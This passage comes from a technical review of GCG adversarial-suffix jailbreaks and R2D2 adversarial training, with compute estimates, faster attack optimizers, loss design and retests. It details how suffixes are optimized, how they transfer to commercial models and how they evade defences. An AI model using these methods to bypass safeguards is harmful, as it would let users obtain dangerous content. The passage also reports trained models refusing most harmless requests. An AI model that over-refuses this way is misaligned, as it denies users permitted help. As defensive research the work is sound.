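An attacker can reuse one suffix on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 harmful requests together, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Scoring every candidate on all 25 requests would take up to 6.4 million forward passes, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each new request. Suffixes computed on open models also worked on some commercial models of the time, whose weights the researchers could not see. When they tried four suffixes on each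 request, at least one succeeded on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 2% of requests to Claude 2. A developer cannot reuse a suffix as freely in training, because a model trained on the same one over and over could learn to recognize that string.

### Model size, suffix length and the robustness of the target

By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with $N$ parameters, a search with $B$ candidates per step, $T$ steps and $D$ tokens of text per candidate therefore takes roughly

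$$C\approx 2\,N\,D\,B\,T$$

operations. If the request, suffix and target opening together come to 50 tokens, a standard search on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about $1.8\times10^{17}$ operations. An A100 running at half its peak speed would need 19 minutes, close to Mazeika and colleagues' figure. The text length and speed are assumptions, but the estimate suggests that most of the 20 minutes goes on necessary arithmetic. To save much more time, a search has to test fewer candidates or make each test cheaper.

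The compute needed per suffix should also rise in proportion to model size. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.3 A100-hours per suffix, plus some overhead because the model does not fit on one processor. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect the number of steps to change with size. The published timings in this section all come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and today's strongest models may behave differently.

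A longer suffix makes every forward pass longer, and attacking a more resistant model may take both a longer suffix and more steps. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, measured this increase on a deliberately simple task. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models never to output the word "purple", then used GCG to make them output it. Before this training, a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 steps was enough for Llama-IT, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model. After DPO training against the word, the search needed 100 tokens and 500 steps. After further training on prompts with adversarial suffixes, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

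The final search used 23 times as many steps as the search against the untrained model, and its suffix was 15 times as long. It therefore took between 23 and 345 times as much compute, depending on how much of the text the suffix made up. The experiment does not establish a general rule, though. Kim and colleagues recorded settings at which GCG found a suffix easily, which may not be the settings that need the least compute. For Vicuna, the recorded number of steps fell from 1,000 to 500 after the training on suffixes.

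Each suffix took them an average of 12 hours on one A100. This is 36 times the HarmBench figure, partly because they optimized each suffix on ten questions, and partly because trained models needed longer suffixes and more steps. They computed 30 suffixes for each DPO-trained model, 20 for further training and 10 for testing. At the average rate, that is 360 A100-hours per model. A DPO fine-tuning run on the same kind of model took less than one A100-hour, so almost all the computation went into finding the suffixes.

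Failed searches also add to the computation needed for each success. In HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 31.8% of attempts against Llama 2 7B Chat, so at 20 minutes per attempt, each success took about 63 minutes of computation on average. Kim and colleagues could always break Llama-IT after DPO training by adding search steps, however much data they had trained it on. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could not reach a low loss on their R2D2 model within the number of steps they tested, and it is unclear whether a much longer search would have succeeded.

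### Faster searches

Later optimizers have made the search faster, though by much less than the gap between a GCG suffix and a continuous attack. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) timed GCG against two variants from 2025. I-GCG can replace several tokens in one step and uses more varied target openings, while GJO drops some unnecessary requirements on how the response should look. The paper also added its own method, breadth-oriented search, to all three. Ordinary GCG follows one chain of swaps to the end, even if an early swap was a poor choice. Breadth-oriented search runs several shorter searches and continues only the most promising. When ranking suffixes, it gives extra weight to the requests that are still hardest to break.

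| Optimizer | Time alone | Success alone | Time with breadth-oriented search | Success with breadth-oriented search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | 471 minutes | 43.7% | 195 minutes | 78.7% |
| I-GCG (2025) | 410 minutes | 29.8% | 172 minutes | 66.8% |
| GJO (2025) | 340 minutes | 64.3% | 166 minutes | 82.7% |

The times are for optimizing one suffix on 20 requests together, using Llama 2 7B Chat on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, so they are not comparable with HarmBench's 20 minutes for one request on an A100. The success rates are for 200 test requests to the same model. On its own, I-GCG was 13% faster than GCG but succeeded less often. GJO was 28% faster than GCG and succeeded more often. The fastest combination, GJO with breadth-oriented search, was 2.8 times as fast as plain GCG.

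The improvement in success is easier to explain than the saving in time. Xiao and colleagues attribute the saving to dividing the search into stages, but they kept the total number of updates at 500, which should take about as long in ten short searches as in one long one unless each update takes less time or some run in parallel. The paper also looks unfinished in places, as the caption of one appendix table calls its standard deviations placeholders to be filled in by hand. The halved times need an independent check before a developer relies on them.

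Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, took a different approach and removed the backward pass. A forward pass already produces long lists of internal numbers, called hidden states, at every layer. Ciosek and colleagues recorded hidden states and true gradients on a set of training prompts, then fitted a linear formula that predicts one from the other:

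$$\hat g=A\,h+b$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state from an intermediate layer, $\hat g$ is the predicted gradient, and $A$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters. During an attack, the program can stop the forward pass at that layer and apply the formula. This version of GCG uses the predicted gradient only to shortlist candidates. It still tests them with full forward passes, so a poor prediction wastes tests but cannot make a bad suffix score well.

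This version produced suffixes 1.5 to 3 times as fast and, where there were successes to compare, successful ones 2 to 2.4 times as fast. On HarmBench requests, the success rate went from 17.2% to 19.4% for Llama 2 7B and from 49.4% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller open model, but both differences are within the margin of error. Random suffixes, chosen without any search, succeeded on 8.1% and 5.9% of requests, so the predicted gradients clearly helped. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, neither version of GCG succeeded on more than 5% of requests.

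The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase in throughput, is for an attack on embeddings, not GCG. On Qwen3-4B, successful embedding attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

Even the smaller gain for GCG may not carry over to a standard search. In a step with 512 candidates, the forward and backward passes for the gradient account for only about 0.6% of the arithmetic, so removing them would save very little. The gradient can take up a larger share of the time in much shorter searches like those Ciosek and colleagues ran, which took roughly 5 to 10 seconds per suffix with exact gradients. Their method speeds up these quick, fairly weak attacks, but there is no evidence yet that it speeds up a thorough search.

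The prediction formula is also harder to use in training than in an attack on a finished model. In one of the embedding experiments, fitting it took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the time saved made up for this only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples. Ciosek and colleagues warn that the formula may need refitting after a model update. Someone attacking or testing a model with fixed weights can fit it once. During adversarial training, however, the weights change after every batch, so the formula may become outdated before it has saved as much time as it took to fit.

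Even if a full GCG search became 2.8 times as fast, finding a new suffix would still take about as much compute as 31,000 ordinary training steps. Developers who train on suffixes have therefore looked for larger reductions by reusing old suffixes, searching for shorter ones or training another model to generate them. Attackers can also use every improvement in the search itself. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people bypass safeguards as well as test them. An attacker may need only one suffix that works, while a developer has to find thousands and keep replacing them as the model changes.

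## Training on suffixes that are re-optimized as the model changes

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to adapt adversarial training to language models without the compute-heavy inner search for attacks. They trained instead on a fixed set of prompts that crowdworkers had written for Anthropic's red-teaming dataset in 2022.

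### Fixed attack prompts in ordinary fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model without safety training, on Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions with answers. They mixed in harmful prompts paired with a stock refusal at a rate of 0.2, or about one training example in five. They kept most of the data harmless so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. In a second run, they trained a model already fine-tuned on Alpaca for 500 more steps on the mixture.

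They then sent the models harmful requests, with and without a GCG suffix they had optimized on two other models, Vicuna and Guanaco. To check general quality, they used AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model.

| Starting model and training | AlpacaEval | Success of plain requests | Success with a suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no harmful prompts | 48.5% | 95% | 96% |
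| LLaMA, mixing rate 0.2 | 45.0% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca, mixing rate 0.2, 500 steps | 47.4% | 89% | 95% |

The training had almost no effect. In the better of the two runs, it lowered the success rate of plain requests by six points, but adding the suffix undid nearly all of that reduction.

This is only weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Without adversarial training, the model complied with 95% of harmful requests even when nobody attacked it, so a suffix could hardly raise the rate. The trained models had barely learned to refuse. Meta found that a few thousand safe demonstrations were enough to teach Llama 2 to refuse, so this particular data or set-up may be to blame. The training prompts were also written by people, and none contained an optimized suffix like those in the test, which is why Jain and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

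Jain and colleagues also tried adding an ascent step, which lowered the probability of the inappropriate response recorded in the dataset. At a mixing rate of 0.2, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". At 0.1 and 0.05, it repeated a single token in response to almost every prompt. They reported no robustness figures for these models because the models were unusable.

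### Why fixed prompts go stale

Training on fixed suffixes would have brought the training data closer to the test, but a fixed suffix becomes less useful as training continues. GCG chooses tokens that work on one set of weights. Suppose a suffix makes the limerick model begin "Sure, here is a limerick" with a probability of 0.9. Training on that suffix might lower the probability to 0.01. The prompt then produces very little loss, so further training on it barely changes the weights. But a suffix that nobody has computed may still raise the probability to 0.8. A developer who looks only at the stored suffixes will see the loss fall and may conclude that the model is robust.

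Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, measured how much stored suffixes can understate a model's vulnerability. They saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model during adversarial training and attacked each copy in two ways, using 400 harmful behaviours. One attack reused a set of GCG suffixes computed on a single copy, and the other ran GCG again on each copy. After 250 training updates, the reused suffixes succeeded on 3.5% of behaviours and the new ones on 41.5%. After 500 updates, the figures were 25% and 61.3%.

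Lan and colleagues used the stored suffixes only for testing, but a static training set would have the same weakness. With such a set, the problem would have seemed almost solved at 250 updates, even though a new search could still break the model on two behaviours out of five.

### Reusing an attack instead of starting again

A developer could avoid stale suffixes by running a full GCG search before every update, but at 20 minutes per suffix this is too slow. Mazeika and colleagues borrowed a less computationally intensive approach from image recognition, where generating attacks also slowed training, though less severely. Training an image classifier against a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

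*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of this computation. The backward pass that computes how to change the weights can also compute how to change the image, with almost no extra computation, so the method updates the model and the attack together. One pass gives the attack only one step, which is too weak, so the method trains on each batch of images several times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes over the dataset. It keeps the perturbation between repetitions and uses it as the starting point for the next batch.

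The method worked well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With eight repetitions per batch, training took 785 minutes, and the classifier kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Standard adversarial training with seven-step attacks took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%. The fast method was slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 86.0% against 87.3%. Under Shafahi and colleagues' training schedule, the defence added only five minutes to the 780 needed to train without attacks. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that this schedule took more than 200 passes over the data and over 10 hours, while a standard CIFAR-10 classifier could be trained in minutes.

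Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) adopts this work's idea of keeping an attack and improving it, but not the shared backward pass. Sharing that pass would save very little with GCG, because GCG uses nearly all its computation to test token swaps.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes ATTA, a closer parallel to R2D2. Shafahi and colleagues' program reuses a perturbation mainly while it repeats one batch, whereas ATTA stores perturbations and reuses them on the next pass over the dataset, after the model has trained on many other images. R2D2 does much the same with suffixes. Both methods depend on an old attack remaining a useful starting point after a modest change in the weights, even if it no longer succeeds.

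### One round of R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the model learned to hold a conversation and to refuse attacks in the same training run. They called the result Zephyr 7B + R2D2 because they built on the training code for Zephyr, a chat model made from the same base. They chose GCG for the inner search because it was the most effective attack they had found on robust models such as Llama 2.

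The training program works as follows:

1. It sets up a pool of 180 test cases. Each consists of an attack prompt and the target opening that GCG tries to make the model produce.
2. It draws 8 cases at random and runs 5 GCG steps on each, using the model's current weights and starting from the prompt already in the pool.
3. It calculates the toward and away losses on the 8 updated prompts, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on conversations from a dataset called UltraChat.
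4. It adds these losses together, updates the weights once, and keeps the improved prompts in the pool.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made 500 updates. After every 50, it resets a random 20% of the pool.

Each update draws 8 of the 180 cases, so a given case is drawn once every 22.5 updates on average, and about a tenth of the pool is never drawn in a stretch of 50 updates. Each suffix is therefore somewhat out of date when it is drawn, and the five GCG steps have to re-optimize it against the current model before the model trains on it.

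Mazeika and colleagues added the resets to make the suffixes more varied. GCG changes one token at a time, so a suffix that stays in the pool often resembles its earlier versions. Without resets, the model might learn to recognize 180 slowly changing strings instead of becoming harder to attack. Restarting some of the searches gives them a chance to find different suffixes.

### What each loss does

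R2D2 combines the toward and away losses with a utility loss, the term that trains the model on ordinary requests. The published algorithm simply adds the three. The implementation that Lan and colleagues ran gives half weight to the two safety terms:

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\;\underbrace{-\,0.5\log\big(1-p_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,0.5\log p_\theta(r\mid x_i)}_{\text{toward}}$$

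Here $x_i$ is an attack prompt with its current suffix, $t_i$ is its target opening, $r$ is a fixed refusal, and $y$ is the normal answer to an ordinary request $x$.

Xhonneux and colleagues took over the same weights for their continuous method and attribute them to the HarmBench paper.

In a simplified case, the target opening and the refusal are one token each. With a newly optimized suffix, the model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9 and the refusal 0.05, so the away loss is 2.30 and the toward loss is 3.00. If the utility loss is 1.20, the total is $1.20+1.15+1.50=3.85$. Later in training, the model might give the harmful token a probability of 0.01 and the refusal 0.9 on the same prompt, while the utility loss has risen to 1.25. The total is then about 1.31. The model has become slightly worse at ordinary conversation, but the total loss has fallen by two-thirds. Only the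 utility term discourages unnecessary refusals, and it does so only for requests like those in UltraChat.

The away loss directly opposes GCG. GCG minimizes $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful opening, and R2D2 minimizes the away loss, $-\log(1-p)$. Jain and colleagues' ascent step also lowers $p$, but it minimizes $\log p$, which behaves very differently from $-\log(1-p)$ when $p$ is small. The table below compares these two losses for a single token. The last two columns give the derivative of each loss with respect to the token's score, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. A larger derivative means that training pushes the score down harder.

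| Probability $p$ | GCG loss, $-\log p$ | Away loss, $-\log(1-p)$ | Push from the away loss | Push from the ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The away loss has a strong effect on the model while the harmful token is likely and little effect once it is rare. The ascent step has its strongest effect when the token is already rare, and since $\log p$ has no lower limit, the model can always improve the objective by making the token rarer. This probably explains why Jain and colleagues' models collapsed, since the easiest way to keep lowering the probability of thousands of ordinary words in harmful responses may be to stop producing normal language.

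The implementation also drops the away term for any token whose $\log p$ is below −5, a probability of about 0.0067. The loss there is only 0.0068 and the push is equally small, so removing the term changes little in a single update. But these pushes can add up over many tokens and hundreds of updates, and making an already unlikely token less likely has no benefit. If a later GCG step raises the token's probability above the threshold, the term applies again.

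A threshold is far more important for a loss based on $\log p$. Xhonneux and colleagues used that formula in their continuous training and found in early experiments that the away loss tended to dominate the others. When training pushed it too low, models stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers cut off the loss, in most runs at the same value of −5. They also tried R2D2's formula, $-\log(1-p)$, but could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. The gentler formula is therefore not always the better choice. However, they attacked embeddings, so their result doesn't show which formula works better with suffixes.

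The implementation also differs from the published formula by applying the away loss to each target token separately and averaging the results. Suppose the limerick model's target has six tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.01 but, once that token is produced, would give each of the next five a probability of 0.95. The probability of the whole opening is about 0.008, so a loss on the whole string would be close to zero and training would barely change the model. Averaged over tokens, the loss is about 2.5, nearly all of it from the last five.

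The model thus learns to abandon a harmful answer after starting it, as well as not to start. This is useful because an attacker may find some other way past the first word. The away loss directly lowers the probability of the later tokens in a harmful answer, which the toward loss does not. The toward loss does make the first harmful token less likely, because a refusal and a harmful answer normally begin with different tokens and making one more likely makes the other less likely. The drawback of the away loss is that it also lowers the probability of harmless words such as "here" and "is" in the context of an attack. The utility loss has to keep this from spreading to ordinary conversation.

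Training could also use a different attack with the toward loss. GCG optimizes a suffix to make the harmful answer likely, which is not quite the same as making the refusal unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues suggested computing a separate attack for each loss, but left this for future work and noted that it would require more computation.

### The compute budget

Mazeika and colleagues report that the whole run took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. The published settings determine how much searching it contained:

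| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Times a case is drawn, in total | 500 updates × 8 cases | 4,000 |
| GCG steps in total | 4,000 × 5 steps | 20,000 |
| GCG steps per case, without resets | 20,000 ÷ 180 | about 111 |
| Time for a full new search at every draw | 4,000 × 20 minutes | about 1,333 A100-hours |
| Reported time for the whole run | 16 hours × 8 processors | 128 A100-hours |

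A standard GCG search takes 500 steps, so the 20,000 steps equal only 40 standard searches. Preparing a static set with one full search for each of the 180 cases would take 90,000 steps, or 60 A100-hours, and the suffixes would become less effective as the model changed. R2D2 needs fewer steps because it starts from a model that has not learned to refuse. At first, weak suffixes or none at all are enough to get harmful answers, and the search has to find stronger ones only as the model gets better at refusing.

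The figures of 1,333 and 128 hours are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the search and the second covers everything. If the 20 minutes refer to a 500-step search, as the arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model suggests, one step takes 2.4 seconds, and the 20,000 steps in R2D2 would take about 13 A100-hours. That is about a hundredth of the time needed to search afresh at every draw, but it leaves about 115 of the 128 hours unexplained.

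Ordinary training accounts for some of the rest. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model without attacks for 500 updates in 2.2 hours on one A800, a GPU similar to the A100. Their batches appear to have held 16 conversations, while Xhonneux and colleagues, citing the project's code, report that R2D2's held 224 ordinary examples. Scaling the time by 14 to match gives about 30 hours. Adding the search time brings this to 43 hours, a third of the reported total.

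GCG steps may also run much more slowly inside a training program than in a separate attack. The program has to hold the data for both training and the search in memory, which can force it to test candidates in smaller groups, and some processors may sit idle while others finish. Lan and colleagues' repetition of R2D2 suggests such a slowdown. With the same pool size, number of draws and search steps, it took 186.9 hours of processor time on H100s, which are faster than A100s. Over 20,000 GCG steps, that averages 34 seconds per step, about 14 times the expected 2.4. That time includes the ordinary training and saving a copy of the model every five updates, but the search steps and the idle time around them must have taken most of it.

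Alternatively, the program may draw 8 cases on each processor rather than 8 in total. The eight-processor run would then have included 160,000 GCG steps, which would have taken 107 hours at 2.4 seconds each. Adding the ordinary training gives 137 hours, close to the reported 128. However, the HarmBench paper describes 8 cases per iteration, which most naturally means 8 across all processors.

Uncertainty about these settings affects a widely quoted comparison between R2D2 and continuous adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that a full R2D2 run takes 165.6 million forward and backward passes, 299 times as many as the more compute-intensive of their two continuous methods. They assumed 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts in each, whereas the HarmBench paper gives 500 and 8. At 2.4 seconds per search step, the search alone would then have taken 213 A100-hours, more than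 Mazeika and colleagues report for the entire run. With the published settings, the total falls to about 10.5 million passes, which is 19 times as many as the more compute-intensive continuous method takes and 45 times as many as the other.

R2D2 also saves computation by searching less thoroughly. Each reset restarts 36 cases, and nine of the ten resets happen early enough to matter. The full run therefore covers 504 separate suffixes, with an average of 40 GCG steps each. Only about 24 of the original 180 are likely to avoid every reset and receive the full 111 steps. A standard attack on the finished model spends 500 steps on a single suffix, about 12 times the training average, against weights that no longer change.

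## How R2D2 models performed under later tests

### The 2024 results

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 in 2024, they tested the finished model against all the text attacks in HarmBench. GCG, the attack used in its training, succeeded on 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat. Only those two Llama 2 models had a lower average ASR across all the attacks. The R2D2 model also seemed to keep its general quality. On MT-Bench, where a judge model marks a chat model's answers out of 10, it scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, a comparable chat model.

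The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. In PAIR, another language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's response. TAP works similarly but tries several revisions at once and drops the unpromising ones. In the few-shot attack, a language model writes new prompts by imitating earlier ones that came close to working. The table compares the R2D2 model with the original Zephyr 7B, which had no safety training, and with Llama 2. It covers all 400 text behaviours in HarmBench, and its GCG figures differ slightly from the headline ones.

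| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B + R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves human-written templates) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
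| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 lowered the ASR of every attack, but it lowered TAP's by less than six points. Llama 2 was far more robust than R2D2 to every attack in the table except GCG. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a developer may need to train on several kinds of attack to get protection that generalizes.

In the first two rows, plain requests succeeded against the R2D2 model more often than requests with a GCG suffix. About three-quarters of this difference comes from HarmBench's 100 contextual behaviours, in which the request refers to a passage of background text. On these, plain requests succeeded 48% of the time and requests with a GCG suffix 21%. For Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG did better than plain requests, as expected, at 58% against 3%. The R2D2 model had apparently learned to treat the suffix as a reason to refuse. An attacker can avoid this refusal by leaving the suffix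 off, so the 5.9% figure understates how often the model gave harmful answers.

It is unclear how much of R2D2's improvement over Zephyr 7B came from the search for suffixes. Zephyr 7B complied with most plain requests because nobody had trained it to refuse them, so some of R2D2's advantage must come from learning to refuse at all. A fairer comparison would have included a model trained to refuse the same requests without suffixes.

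### The 2025 retest

*MIXAT* retested the released R2D2 weights in 2025 on 40 HarmBench behaviours, excluding those that ask for copyrighted text. GCG succeeded on none of them, persuasive rewordings on 65%, and human-written jailbreaks on 45%. For 77.5% of the behaviours, at least one attack in the suite succeeded.

The more damaging results came from tests of harmless requests, most of which R2D2 refused. The Harmless test consists of 40 simple questions phrased like HarmBench's harmful ones. R2D2 answered 30.0% of them, and Zephyr 7B answered them all. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that a cautious model might mistake for dangerous ones. R2D2 complied with 33.6% of these and Zephyr 7B with 98.8%. A model can refuse most such questions and still do well on MT-Bench, which was not designed to detect over-refusal.

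Even on MT-Bench, the loss looked bigger than in the 2024 comparison, which used Mistral's chat model instead of Zephyr 7B. The R2D2 model scored 50.2% and Zephyr 7B scored 61.4%. Zephyr 7B had gone through DPO to make it more helpful, so R2D2 may not account for the whole gap.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions that tests knowledge, the R2D2 model and Zephyr 7B scored nearly the same, 56.1% and 56.2%, when the questions were given without the chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message in a real conversation. With the template, the R2D2 model scored 47.8% and Zephyr 7B 55.6%. The R2D2 model still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in the format in which people would talk to it.

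### Conflicting results for PAIR and TAP

PAIR and TAP succeeded against R2D2 much less often in the retest than in the original 2024 evaluation. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of behaviours, compared with 48.0% originally, and TAP on 15%, compared with 60.8%. Leaving out the copyright behaviours, on which attacks rarely succeed, widens the gap by raising the 2024 rates on HarmBench's test set to about 60% for PAIR and 78% for TAP.

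Both evaluations used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to write the attack prompts, and HarmBench's judge to decide which responses counted as harmful. But PAIR also needs a judge during the attack, to give the attacking model feedback on how close each attempt came. The 2024 evaluation used Mixtral for this too, while the retest used GPT-4o and required a score of 10 out of 10. The retest also compressed the R2D2 model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save memory. On a Zephyr model trained with continuous attacks, the same compression lowered PAIR's ASR from 75% to 65%.

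Chance may have played a larger part. *MIXAT* ran PAIR three times on a Zephyr model trained with continuous attacks, and it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the same 40 behaviours. The paper did not repeat the attack on R2D2, so one unlucky run for the attacker could account for much of the difference.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the low figures reflect poor searches. An attacker with access to the target should be able to do at least as well as one using prompts written for another model, but both TAP and PAIR did worse. TAP prompts written for the undefended Zephyr 7B succeeded on 25% of behaviours when the researchers sent them to the R2D2 model, while TAP prompts written for the R2D2 model itself succeeded on 15%. PAIR prompts written for a different defended model succeeded against R2D2 on 20% of behaviours, and those written for R2D2 succeeded on 7.5%.

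The researchers also took 40 harmful requests from XSTest and repeated four of the tests:

| Attack | HarmBench requests, Zephyr 7B | HarmBench requests, R2D2 | XSTest requests, Zephyr 7B | XSTest requests, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 85.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
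| At least one of the four | 100.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

On the XSTest requests, PAIR worked almost as well against the R2D2 model as against the undefended one. An attacker who tried all four methods would have succeeded equally often against both models. These results match the 2024 figures much better than the retest's results on HarmBench requests do, and there is little reason to think R2D2 protects a model from PAIR or TAP.

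PAP and the human-written jailbreaks, by contrast, had higher success rates in the retest than in 2024, probably because successes were counted differently. HarmBench averages over all the prompts written for a behaviour, and uses five persuasion strategies for PAP. The retest used ten and apparently counted a behaviour as broken if any of them worked. The undefended model's PAP rate also rose, from 32.9% to 87.5%. The higher rates therefore don't mean that R2D2 had become less robust, but they are closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

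### Other models and other training attacks

R2D2 also gave uneven protection when it was used with models other than Zephyr and a training attack other than GCG. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) applied it to three small models that were easy to jailbreak, training them on an attack called SimpleAdaptive. The average ASR fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive stopped working, and several attacks that use similar long templates or suffixes almost stopped working. PAIR still succeeded on 21% of attempts and PAP on 19%. Crescendo, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation, worked almost as well as before.

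PAIR's 21% success rate is much lower than its 48% against the original R2D2 model, so the choice of training attack or base model matters. But all the attacks that stopped working resembled the one used in training.

Adaptive attacks in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) raised the attack success rate against the released Zephyr model to 100%, from 61% for HarmBench's best attack.

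### What happens during training

Lan and colleagues followed an R2D2 model through its 500 updates, whereas these earlier evaluations all tested finished models. They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B in two separate runs, one with R2D2 and one on ordinary UltraChat conversations alone. Both runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They saved copies during training and tested each for robustness, over-refusal and usefulness.

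The fixed-source robustness test used the same stored GCG suffixes on every copy of the R2D2 model, so any change in the attack success rate (ASR) must come from the model. The recomputed test, which used new suffixes for each copy, gives a better idea of the real risk but takes far more computation, so it covered only three copies.

Three people rated the usefulness of responses to 60 harmless prompts, including everyday questions, writing tasks and coding. They gave 0 for a refusal or useless answer, 1 for a partly helpful answer and 2 for a clearly helpful one. They did not know which copy had produced each response.

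| Updates | Fixed-source GCG, plain fine-tuning | Fixed-source GCG, R2D2 | Recomputed GCG, R2D2 | XSTest requests refused, R2D2 | Mean usefulness (0–2), R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 57.0% | 0% | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| 250 | 58.8% | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0.78 |
| 500 | 57.8% | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 1.12 |

After 50 updates, the R2D2 model looked perfectly robust, even to recomputed attacks. But it got the same scores as a program that refuses every input would, because it also refused every safe request in XSTest and all 60 harmless prompts in the usefulness test.

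The model then began to answer questions again, but attacks also began to work. After 500 updates it refused 13% of the 60 harmless prompts, and its usefulness score was close to the plainly fine-tuned model's 1.22. But recomputed GCG suffixes succeeded on 61.3% of the 400 behaviours, and even the stored ones had begun to work, perhaps because the model had become more willing to answer almost any request. None of the copies tested was both useful and robust. A copy from between 100 and 250 updates, when the model stopped refusing everything, might have been a better compromise, but Lan and colleagues did not measure usefulness or recompute attacks in that interval.

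Recomputed AutoDAN attacks succeeded on 15.8% of behaviours after 250 updates and 27.0% after 500. The model was more vulnerable to GCG, even though it had been trained on GCG attacks and not on AutoDAN. The short GCG searches used in training may have stopped finding the suffixes that still worked, so that training on ordinary conversations made the model more likely to answer again.

Lan and colleagues also searched the model for a refusal direction, a pattern in its internal numbers that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and can be used to turn refusal up or down. They considered only directions whose removal barely changed the model's responses to safe prompts. In the R2D2 model, the best direction was in a late layer (23 or 24) up to update 100 and in the first layer by update 250. With plain fine-tuning, it had moved to an early layer by update 50, though that model was much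 less robust. Refusal did not come to depend on more independent directions in either model. The amount of change did not explain robustness either, since the directions rotated further under plain fine-tuning (53°) than under R2D2 (43°). Removing a group of three directions from the R2D2 model after 500 updates surprisingly made it refuse more. The fixed-source ASR fell from 25% to zero, but XSTest refusals rose from 22.8% to 96.8% and mean usefulness fell from 1.12 to 0.42. Refusal of harmful requests was evidently hard to separate from refusal of harmless ones, at least with this method.

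### A learned boundary or broad refusal?

The R2D2 model's refusals of harmful and harmless requests largely rose and fell together. The simplest explanation is that the model first learned to refuse everything and then gradually unlearned it. If R2D2 had taught it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it should have kept refusing the harmful ones as it began answering the harmless ones again.

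R2D2 training did, however, leave the model with some ability to refuse selectively. After 500 updates, fixed-source suffixes still worked less than half as often on the R2D2 model as on the one with plain fine-tuning, although their usefulness scores were similar. On StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful harmful information a model gives, the R2D2 model scored 0.264 and the plainly fine-tuned model scored 0.465 (lower is safer).

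It is hard to tell how much R2D2 helped, because Lan and colleagues did not recompute attacks on the model with plain fine-tuning. That model's 57.8% attack success rate comes from stored suffixes, and new ones would probably have done better. The 61.3% rate for recomputed attacks on the R2D2 model therefore doesn't show that R2D2 achieved nothing. Comparing the models on suffixes from a fixed source is also biased, because a suffix tends to work best on models similar to the one it came from.

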